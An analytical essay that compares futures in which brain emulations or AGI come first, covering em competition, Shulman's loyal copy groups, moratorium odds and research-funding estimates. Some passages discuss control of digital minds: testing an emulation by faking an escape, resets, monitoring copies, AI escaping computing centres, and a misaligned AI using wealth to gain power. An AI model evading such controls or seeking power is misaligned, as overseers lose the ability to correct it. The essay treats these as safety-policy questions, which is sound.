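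In *Book Review*, Alexander extends this reasoning from workers to the whole economy. He imagines a battery company that replaces its staff with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Automated banks then replace its shareholders, and companies that need batteries for their own trucks replace its customers. Each step increases efficiency, but by the end the batteries serve no human purpose. Alexander sees the em economy as an early stage of this process.

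The last steps in his example need more explanation than the earlier ones, because a firm saves money by replacing workers, but its owners have no reason to give up their wealth. In Hanson's scenario, biological humans own a great deal and spend it on what they want. Bostrom gives three ways such owners could still lose out: more productive rivals might rob them, openly or by influencing governments; their values, or their heirs', might change; and each might leave others to pay for preserving human-like minds. They might also survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, which Bostrom would still regard as a disaster because of what the rest could have been used for.

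In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) argues that human minds have stayed human partly because people had no alternative. They could not, for example, build superintelligent AI or hand over all their thinking to outside programs. He compares what might happen once they can to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that biologists copied repeatedly in a test tube. The strands no longer needed to infect anything, so shorter ones, which copied faster, took over.

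*Ems evolve* (2017), on McCluskey's blog, explains why the author does not fear a world of minds without experience, and complains that people sometimes seem to use this worry as an excuse to oppose Hanson's scenario. The complaint is reasonable. Bostrom's mechanism needs only copying, editing and competition, so conventional AIs could go through the same process, and they might have fewer human traits to lose.

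Careful copying alone could not prevent these outcomes. Even if uploads checked every copy for errors, new kinds of mind would still emerge as uploads combined modules, learned or adopted new ideas. Some of the original people would also choose to outsource. Bostrom thinks it would be better to change which kinds of mind succeed, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising human-like minds. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement.

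### Groups of loyal copies that halt further change

Ems might be unusually well suited to creating such an order. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers groups of related ems whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. Shulman calls these groups superorganisms, and he compared them to the social insects in an Oxford seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

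A group of ems would be more productive if its members were willing to be deleted. The group could save an em at its most alert, make a new copy for each short task, and delete each copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. The group could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems that cared mainly about their own survival would object to both practices.

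Many people might accept such a life. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might see deletion the way a soldier sees dying for her country, and take comfort that other copies would continue their projects. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another, and might train them to do so.

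The same method could keep a group's values fixed. Its members could test one em exhaustively, save it in a trusted state and use copies of that state for every sensitive job. They would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before its opinions could drift. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way, and might assign a copy to watch each resident.

Two such governments could also enforce a treaty. They would form inspection teams with members from each side and run them inside software that both sides could examine. Team members could send only short, public messages, and each could raise an alarm independently. Regular resets would erase their memory of any military secrets they had seen. Shulman suggests that ems could build a singleton by adding more parties to the arrangement, and use it to stop the kind of competition Bostrom fears.

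This could preserve human-like minds for a very long time, but perhaps in a terrible society. Shulman notes that the same power could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian one permanent. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky similarly imagines software that resets a whole community if its rulers or its dominant religion change. Superorganisms might also use violence to gain power. Shulman considers a first strike that would destroy an enemy but lead to retaliation killing 90% of the attackers. Most individuals would find that intolerable, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies.

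Timing is also a problem, because competition might change ems' values before any group was strong enough to stop it. A group that became strong enough later would then preserve the wrong minds. Shulman therefore suggests choosing and testing the earliest ems with great care.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are less useful and more expensive than Shulman supposes:

- Successful species and organisations enforce strong loyalty within a body, a team or a firm, but much less across a species or a nation.
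- A mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and finding and correcting every change in their values could be expensive.
- A group that keeps returning to one saved em loses much of what its copies learn, because there may be no easy way to merge their experience. The em that is best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist.
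- Property rights and contracts already deliver most of the gains. An em could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run.

He accepts that copies with the same intensive training would cooperate somewhat more easily, but he sees no reason for that to extend to the whole world.

Hanson's reply is persuasive about an ordinary competitive market, where a group that learns slowly should lose to one that learns quickly. It is less so about a group that already has power, because a regime that wants to prevent change may be glad to give up innovation. His evidence from species and nations is also limited, since no nation has been able to copy a loyal official or restore her to an earlier state.

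This course is most likely if one clan or government gains a large lead early, while ems are still close to the people they came from. Conventional AI could do much the same, because engineers can copy, test and reset it too. The AI's values would then become permanent.

### AGI first, with ems as a later minority

In most forecasts, AGI arrives before ems. Ems would then be too expensive to compete for most work, so there would be no em era. People might still make ems for other reasons, most obviously because some people would want to be uploaded, including those who would otherwise die.

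Others have suggested making ems as a record of human values, which researchers could study when deciding how AI should behave. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives several reasons for doubt. Language models already contain much information about what people value, and researchers can interview people instead of killing them to scan their brains. Values also differ between people, so researchers would need to scan many brains. The most interesting use, finding out what people would conclude after years of reflection, is also the hardest to check, because an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might reach different conclusions from the original. The memo adds that ems would probably arrive too late to influence the early decisions about AGI, but might have a role in the longer run.

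Cost would limit the number of ems at first. At $40,000 an hour, running one em for a year would cost about $350 million. If the price halved twenty times, a year would cost about $330. A wealthy society could then support a very large number of ems who did no useful work, so ems could be numerous without being important to the economy. Karnofsky thinks AI could lead quickly to digital people, whose population might become enormous and spread through the galaxy.

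Ems that live on savings, charity or a public pension might stay human-like for longer than working ems, because they wouldn't have to accept edits that make them more productive. But their survival would depend on who controlled the AGI, and on whether those in control respected the ems' property and rights.

### AGI held back while emulation matures

Governments might instead agree to stop developing AGI and wait for ems. Emulation could then come first even if AGI is technically much easier. Some supporters would like to go further and make an em gradually smarter until it became a superintelligence with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls this unpromising, because even small chemical changes can alter a person's character, and the effects of much larger changes would be hard to interpret.

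The memo gives a 10% chance that ems would be useful for safety in such a world and a 10% chance that politics would then permit a global moratorium, for a combined chance of 1%. Both figures are rough guesses. The 1% covers only worlds where a moratorium exists and ems help to make it worthwhile, but a moratorium could happen for other reasons and still give emulation time to mature.

How long the agreement needs to last depends heavily on when it begins. If it begins just after AI can do most of the research, emulation might take about a year. If it begins well before then, neuroscientists might need the several decades that forecasters expect. The table shows the chance that an agreement lasts long enough, assuming it has the same chance of collapsing every year.

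| Time that emulation takes | 2% chance of collapse each year | 5% each year | 10% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 20 years | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 40 years | 45% | 13% | 1% |

The real chance of collapse would probably change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as cheaper chips made it easier to build AGI in secret. Governments would also have to decide which research to allow. Salamon points out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up both brain-like AI and emulation, so a rule that allowed one and banned the other might be hard to enforce.

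Once ems arrived, the agreement would determine how long their era lasted. Conventional AI would make little progress while the ban held, so ems could do most of the world's work for far longer than ten doublings of the economy. If the economy doubled every month, a ten-year ban would have to survive 120 doublings. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those ten years as 10,000, and ems running at only five times human speed would experience them as fifty. Few treaties between humans have lasted even fifty years without major changes. The ems might keep the ban in force with Shulman's inspection teams, or they might decide after long study that they were ready to build AGI.

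A ban on AGI would not by itself keep ems human-like, because employers could still edit them. Governments would also need to restrict editing, and those restrictions would face the same competitive pressure as Bostrom's tax on outsourcing.

The table compares the six courses. "Human-like period" here means the time when human-like minds in software do most of the world's work.

| Course | Order of arrival | Likely length of the human-like period | What ends it |
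|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual blending | Ems, then AI built partly from em parts | Several doublings, perhaps ten or more | Ems and conventional AI become hard to tell apart |
| Quick second transition | Ems, then AGI | A few doublings or fewer | AGI takes over the work |
| Competition among ems | Ems, with or without AGI later | Until engineers find enough profitable edits, perhaps a few doublings | Edited ems or rented modules replace human-like ones |
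| Loyal groups of copies | Ems, then a halt to further change | Indefinite, if the group forms before its values change | The group loses control or chooses to allow change |
| Ems as a later minority | AGI, then ems at least a year or so later | None from ems, though they could survive indefinitely without working | AGI already does the work when ems arrive |
| AGI held back | Ems, while an agreement prevents AGI | As long as the agreement holds and limits editing | The agreement collapses, or ems decide to build AGI |

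## What the answer implies for priorities today

People who want to improve the long-run future have to choose what to work on before they know which minds will come first. If AGI comes first, most work on the rules of an em economy will go unused. If ems come first, the world will need laws for people whom anyone with enough hardware can copy or delete, and hardly anyone is drafting those laws. Funding might also change which comes first, so it matters which order would be better.

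### Whether human-like successors are preferable

Hanson argues in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that a typical person who wants things like herself to persist should hope that ems come first, because human-like design would then last through more doublings of the economy. In his software example, though, people who only want good software would like each framework replaced neither too early nor too late. Similarly, someone who only wants future minds to be capable or happy has no reason to favour ems merely because they resemble us.

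He says people could also try to influence the distant future by saving money with instructions for spending it, or by building global institutions strong enough to protect what they value. He expects little from either, because individuals and organisations have been short-lived and global governance has mostly not existed. That record is fair evidence against relying on savings, but weaker evidence against global governance, which has hardly been tried.

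Most ems would be poor. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares their position to that of most humans in history and all wild animals, who have also had little more than they needed to survive. On his book's website, he adds that being an em seems good to most ems. In his blog post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), he gives their numbers as a reason to want them sooner, since a vast number of lives worth living adds up to a great deal of good. He acknowledges that others find a world of subsistence-wage ems an abomination.

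Employers would copy people who liked the work, so most ems would probably report liking their lives. Their contentment could be real, but we couldn't infer from it how the rest of us would feel in their place. It is also uncertain how much value large numbers add when a million copies of one person live through nearly the same hour.

All of this assumes that ems have experiences. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Even if the book's economics doesn't depend on whether ems have experiences, the complaint matters here because a future full of ems without them would preserve human behaviour, but nobody would enjoy it. Ems look somewhat safer than conventional AI on this point, since participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were more confident that a brain simulation could have experiences than that a machine learning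 system could.

"Things like us" also describes Hanson's ems only loosely. Most of them may descend from about a thousand people, or one in eight million, whom employers choose for their productivity. Someone who hopes that their religion or language will last might do better with AI systems that have learned from the writing of millions of people, although those systems would not inherit human drives as ems do. Ems might not keep those drives for long, though, because competition would favour copies that had lost some of them. *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* mentions people who would delay ems for this reason. They hope the world will soon organise to limit such changes, and they want as little competition as possible until then.

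Not all human traits are worth preserving, either. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, points out in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. A mind could be kind, curious and happy without being much like a human, and even a very human-like em could lack all of these qualities.

A digital mind's likeness to us is therefore more useful as evidence about that mind than as a goal. Many people are kind and enjoy their lives, so we know this is possible for minds like ours, but we have no such record for unfamiliar minds. This is a good reason to prefer ems to an AI that nobody understands, but a weaker reason to prefer them to an AI whose motives and experiences researchers had learned to check.

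A reader of *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* argued that even a long em era would last only a few years in one solar system, while later civilisations might last for trillions of years and spread much further. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, the ems' own lives would hardly count next to what comes after them, so an em era would matter mainly because of the kind of world it left behind.

### What each answer favours

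If ems will do most of the world's work for ten doublings or more, the rules of their economy deserve attention. But such an era might last only ten months, and legislatures often need longer than that to pass one major law. Humans would have to settle the rules in advance or leave them to the ems, who would have centuries of subjective time to rewrite those rules if they ran at the speeds Hanson describes. Early work is therefore most useful where it affects how the era starts.

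Copying is the obvious place to begin. If a copy of Hanson's contract lawyer refused to repay the loan that paid for her, a court would have to decide whether a contract binds someone who remembers signing it but did not exist when it was signed. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether anyone may copy an em without its consent, and whether ending a spur after an hour's work counts as killing it or as finishing a job.

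Whom to scan matters almost as much, because firms left to themselves would choose only the most productive candidates. A government or charity that wanted a wider range of characters and cultures among the first ems would have to pay for those scans early, before copies of a few people filled most jobs.

Biological humans would need income that did not depend on wages. Suppose someone has $10,000 invested when the economy starts to double every month, and her investments grow half as fast as the economy. After a year they are worth $640,000, although her share of the world's wealth has fallen 64-fold. Someone who started with no investments would have no such gains, so giving everyone a small stake beforehand could prevent a great deal of poverty, provided that courts still enforced property rights. Private insurance could do the same only if insurers held assets that rose in value when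 wages collapsed, because nearly all their customers would claim at once.

In an em era of one or two doublings, ems would matter mostly as the people who built AGI, so their character and judgement would count for more than their productivity. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects that public debate would favour uploading people who were more ethical than average, at least while the technology was new, but grants that market forces could outweigh this effect once firms were making ems for profit. A short era is therefore a reason to choose the first ems for their trustworthiness, and to get agreement on how they will handle AGI before competition begins.

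If AGI comes before emulation, the main task is alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match human values. Emulation becomes a later project that AGI can help with. The treatment of AI systems also becomes urgent, because the first digital minds whose interests matter might be conventional AI.

These two tasks can conflict. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary emulation called Emma. In the story, AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to ban more advanced models, and by 2080 a company has turned to emulation. It builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of people, then tests her goals by tricking her into thinking she has escaped. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They induce fear or stress whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them.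 For office work, they keep resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just returned from a pleasant holiday.

Most of this would be grossly wrong if done to a human, yet each step resembles something that developers do, or might do, to make conventional AI safe. Bradley and Saad describe ten wrongs that alignment could easily involve, including wrongful destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering. They conclude that developers should delay creating systems that merit moral consideration until they have dealt with these problems, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

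In Emma's world, people have held AGI back and waited for emulation, so a moratorium would not avoid the conflict. Cost might limit the harm to ems for some time. One stage of Emma's testing takes about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would require running a million ems at once, which would cost about $350 trillion a year at $40,000 an hour each. Cost doesn't protect language models in this way, because they already run cheaply in great numbers. If future models can suffer, they could be mistreated on a far larger scale than early ems, which is a reason to study their welfare first.

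### Whether an em-first order would be safer

If ems would make the arrival of AGI safer, it might be worth funding research to get them sooner. Eth argues for this, provided that the extra research does not mainly help neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying anyone's brain. Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than either ems or AI built from scratch, because it would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to give chosen values, and would lack the compassion that an em inherits. On this view, safety falls as designs become more like the human brain, then rises steeply when the copy is nearly complete.

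His case for ems starts with how hard it is to specify values such as fairness in terms a machine can use. An em would already have those values to the extent that the person scanned did. Small errors in an em might also be tolerable, because brains survive small disturbances. A bad em would be dangerous, but psychologists know a good deal about recognising antisocial people, and none of the billions of human-level minds that already exist has taken over the world.

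Bostrom's main objection is that an em-first world must get through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of ems carries a 5% risk. Developing ems first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AGI to below about 16%, because 5% plus 16% of the remaining 95% is about 20%. If the arrival of ems carries a 10% risk, the later risk must fall below about 11%.

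Eth thinks AGI built by ems should be safer than AGI built by biological humans. He expects, based on *The Age of Em*, that most ems would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps better at coordinating. But the book describes a fiercely competitive economy, and Eth admits that firms in it might treat safeguards as a luxury. His argument also assumes that ems would think at least a thousand times as fast as humans. On today's chips they might think only five times as fast, which would give them a much smaller advantage.

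Other supporters of faster emulation argue that developers could have a trusted digital person monitor every AI system. They also argue that firms would have less reason to build AGI if ems did more of the work. Both arguments hold only if ems are far cheaper to run than they would be on today's chips.

Writers also disagree about whether an em would be easier to trust. 80,000 Hours lists long experience with human minds as a reason to think that people could understand ems better than other AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* replies that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put much more effort into testing it. Much would depend on the quality of the emulation, because experience with people would be a poor guide to an em with slightly wrong learning rules.

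### Whether the research would bring AGI sooner

Even if it would be safer for emulations to arrive before other advanced AI, money spent on emulation research might do more for conventional AI than for emulation, because AI companies could use the partial successes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this argument and also rejects filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning. It is much easier to find an algorithm that works than the one the human brain uses, so filling the gaps this way would make the system more capable but less human. It might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift as it learned in ways no person does.

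This disagreement affects which research to speed up. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* Hanson wanted to hurry the modelling of brain cells most and scanning somewhat less, and weakly favoured delaying computing. He expected the least disruption if computing matured last, since the first ems would then be expensive and would spread gradually. If cell models came last, the hardware overhang would let a great many ems appear at once, which would make it easier for one group to seize power. Chips have since improved enormously for reasons unrelated to ems, so by his reasoning cell models are now even more urgent. But the post on net harm gives a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as an example of dangerous partial success, so the work Hanson most wants to hurry is among the work its author most wants to avoid.

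Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, takes a position between them. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, he writes that the cortex and some other large regions mostly run learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives first. If researchers understand the learning algorithms first, engineers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

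He thinks wiring maps reveal more about the safer half. A map of the cortex mainly records what one brain has learned, and only indirectly how it learns. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring itself shows much of what each circuit does. Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* makes a similar case to policymakers. It argues that existing maps of small blocks of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these structures could suggest better ways to train AI.

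*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* led to an exchange in which Byrnes and the post's author narrowed their dispute. Byrnes agreed that a project to emulate a human brain would probably do net harm, and the author accepted that the post's argument was not mainly about projects that only map brains. Byrnes pointed out that the brain's deep regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and that laboratories carefully describe about ten a year. At that pace the work would take centuries, but brain maps could show which groups to study first. He also doubted that a whole-brain map would reveal anything about the cortex that small laboratories had not already measured.

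The author replied that AI safety researchers had often promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little extra AI progress, with bad results, and that funders had failed to spot the bad trades. Some good trades probably exist, the author argued, but funders have no way to tell which they are. Byrnes considered this an overreaction and thought each project should be judged on its merits. Their underlying disagreement is about strategy. The author would rather delay AGI for as long as possible, while Byrnes sees no realistic way to delay it indefinitely, so he accepts a small risk of speeding it up for a good chance of learning something about alignment.

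Byrnes has the better argument on mapping, because he can explain why a particular kind of data would help one side more than the other. It is less clear whether the maps will come in time. In 2023 he wrote that it was not crazy to hope for a whole human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer who works on connectomes at Princeton replied in a comment that even a whole mouse connectome in about ten years was somewhat optimistic. A mouse connectome might not be enough, since Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, brain maps will probably contribute little to making it safe.

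Mapping could also keep emulation an option. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands brains well enough to emulate one will also understand them well enough to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody will build that first. But if complete human connectomes were already stored by then, emulation and brain-like AGI might arrive almost together. With good secrecy and luck, he suggests, the world might get a few years in which ems existed but other brain-like AGI did not.

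### What $100 million would buy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulation research is worth funding for safety reasons. Its calculation assumes that emulations arrive about a year after AGI and matter only if a moratorium holds until then, so extra money now would help by shortening the wait.

The first step is to estimate how much extra funding would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI arrives. If AGI is five years away, the author expects other funders to spend $250 million on emulation before then, and the whole field's work to shorten the wait by one month. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total, so the author credits it with 0.3 months, or nine days. The estimate is about the same if AGI is ten years away, because the field has more time to do useful work but the extra money is a smaller share of the total. Nine days may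 be too high for shorter timelines, since the author expects spending to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

The second step estimates how often nine days would matter. If the agreement is very stable, ems arrive in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, it collapses long before they are ready. The money helps only when the agreement lasts almost long enough. With a constant chance *h* of collapse each month, a wait of *T* months and a saving of *d* months, the probability is roughly

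*h* × *d* × e^(−*hT*)

This probability is highest when *h* is 1/*T*, or one in twelve, which gives about 0.9% with *d* at 0.3. The author uses a lower figure, 0.3%, because the real agreement is unlikely to have exactly the fragility that makes speed most valuable.

The remaining two steps are guesses about the world. The first is the memo's 10% chance that ems would be useful for safety and 10% chance that politics would permit a moratorium, or 1% for both. The second is that existential risk would fall by ten percentage points if ems arrived before the moratorium collapsed.

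Multiplying 0.3% by 1% by 1,000 gives an estimated risk reduction of 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points) per billion dollars. The next table shows how this estimate changes when one or more of the guesses change.

| Change | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Ems reduce risk by 100 basis points, not 1,000 | 0.03 |
| The agreement has the fragility that makes speed most valuable | 0.9 |
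| 30% chance of a moratorium, not 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% chance that ems are useful, not 10% | 1.5 |
| The money saves 3 months, not 0.3 | 3 |
| Best-case fragility, 30% for a moratorium and 50% for usefulness | 13.5 |

The guesses are multiplied together, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect on the result, but the time saved and the usefulness of ems are the most open to disagreement. Three months would be a quarter of the wait, and the money could save that much only if it paid for work that AGI could not do quickly itself. Growing neurons and measuring how they learn might qualify, but only if researchers knew beforehand which measurements they would need.

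The author suggests that a smaller investment might be better value, estimating that $10 million would achieve 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. That estimate assumes $10 million would save 0.15 months. The method used for $100 million gives only about 0.04 months, or roughly 0.4 basis points per billion dollars. The advantage of small grants therefore comes from an extra assumption that the first few projects would be unusually good.

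Two omissions matter more than this. The calculation leaves out any benefit in futures where ems arrive before AGI, which is reasonable for someone who expects AGI within twenty years, as the author does, but not for someone who shares Hanson's older view. It also leaves out any harm from speeding up conventional AI. In an appendix, the author estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience funding. By these estimates, spending that amount would bring AGI forward by about 0.2% of a year, or 0.8 days.

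The author calls bringing AGI forward by 0.8 days negligible, but the benefit is tiny too. The gain of 0.03 basis points is canceled out if each day of earlier AGI adds 0.04 basis points of risk, or about 0.14 percentage points per year. Anyone who thinks an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by more than that should expect the $100 million to do more harm than good. The 0.8-day estimate is very uncertain. The author thinks neuroscience most likely contributes nothing to AI progress, and the 3% is an average that allows for less likely cases. According to the author's note, the appendices are also mostly the work of Anthropic's AI model Claude and have been edited less than the rest of the memo.

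The calculation is therefore good evidence that general funding for emulation is an inefficient way to reduce risk from AI, but it can't show whether the net effect is slightly positive or slightly negative. People may still want to fund emulation for other reasons, such as medicine or the hope of surviving death as an em. The calculation also has little bearing on Byrnes's proposal, because maps of the hypothalamus could help with alignment even if nobody ever ran an em.

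### Planning without knowing the answer

An unlikely future can still deserve some attention if few people are preparing for it. As a rough rule, the value of one more person's work on a scenario is proportional to

probability × tractability ÷ number of people already working on it

where tractability means how much a given effort improves the outcome. Suppose AGI-first is six times as likely as ems-first and has sixty times as many people working on it. If both are equally tractable, one more person does ten times as much good by preparing for ems. If work on ems is only a twentieth as tractable, she does half as much.

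Tractability is the main weakness of most em planning today. A detailed code of em law would go unused for decades, and the legislators who eventually needed it might not know it existed. Emulation should also come with more warning than AGI. As 80,000 Hours points out, researchers will very likely emulate simple animals before humans, so lawyers could leave the details until a mouse has been convincingly emulated. AGI might come with no comparable signal. Timing is therefore another reason, besides the survey odds, to put most effort into AGI now.

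A little research on ems is still worthwhile. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that work on governing emulation could be important, and much less sure that speeding it up would be good. Its staff knew of nobody working full-time on whether to pursue emulation. Hiring one or two researchers to study that question would cost a tiny fraction of what a scanning laboratory costs, and would not risk helping to build AGI. Emulation itself is also neglected, but adding researchers there could do harm if the critics are right about partial success.

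The best investments are measures that would help under several answers. Giving people a share of capital would protect them whether ems or AGI took their jobs. Better security for large computing centres would make it harder to steal an em or an AI model, and harder for an AI model to escape. A limit on how many army or police posts can be filled by copies of one mind would guard against both the loyal groups of ems that Shulman describes and a government that staffed its forces with one obedient AI.

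Legal standing for digital minds belongs on the same list, since courts could apply much of it to both ems and conventional AI. People are already working on parts of it. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a round-up from early 2026, describes a growing field with several conferences on AI consciousness and welfare. If ems arrived soon after AGI, rules written for AI in the next few years might be the only ones in force.

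Digital minds could have standing without full citizenship. A ban on needless cruelty would require little sacrifice and would help any mind that might suffer. Ems living on savings would depend on property rights, but these are riskier because a misaligned AI could use wealth to gain power. Protection from deception or memory erasure might prevent safety tests that other people rely on, a conflict Bradley and Saad describe. Voting rights would be the hardest to extend, because if every copy had a vote, anyone who could afford the hardware could win an election by making more copies.
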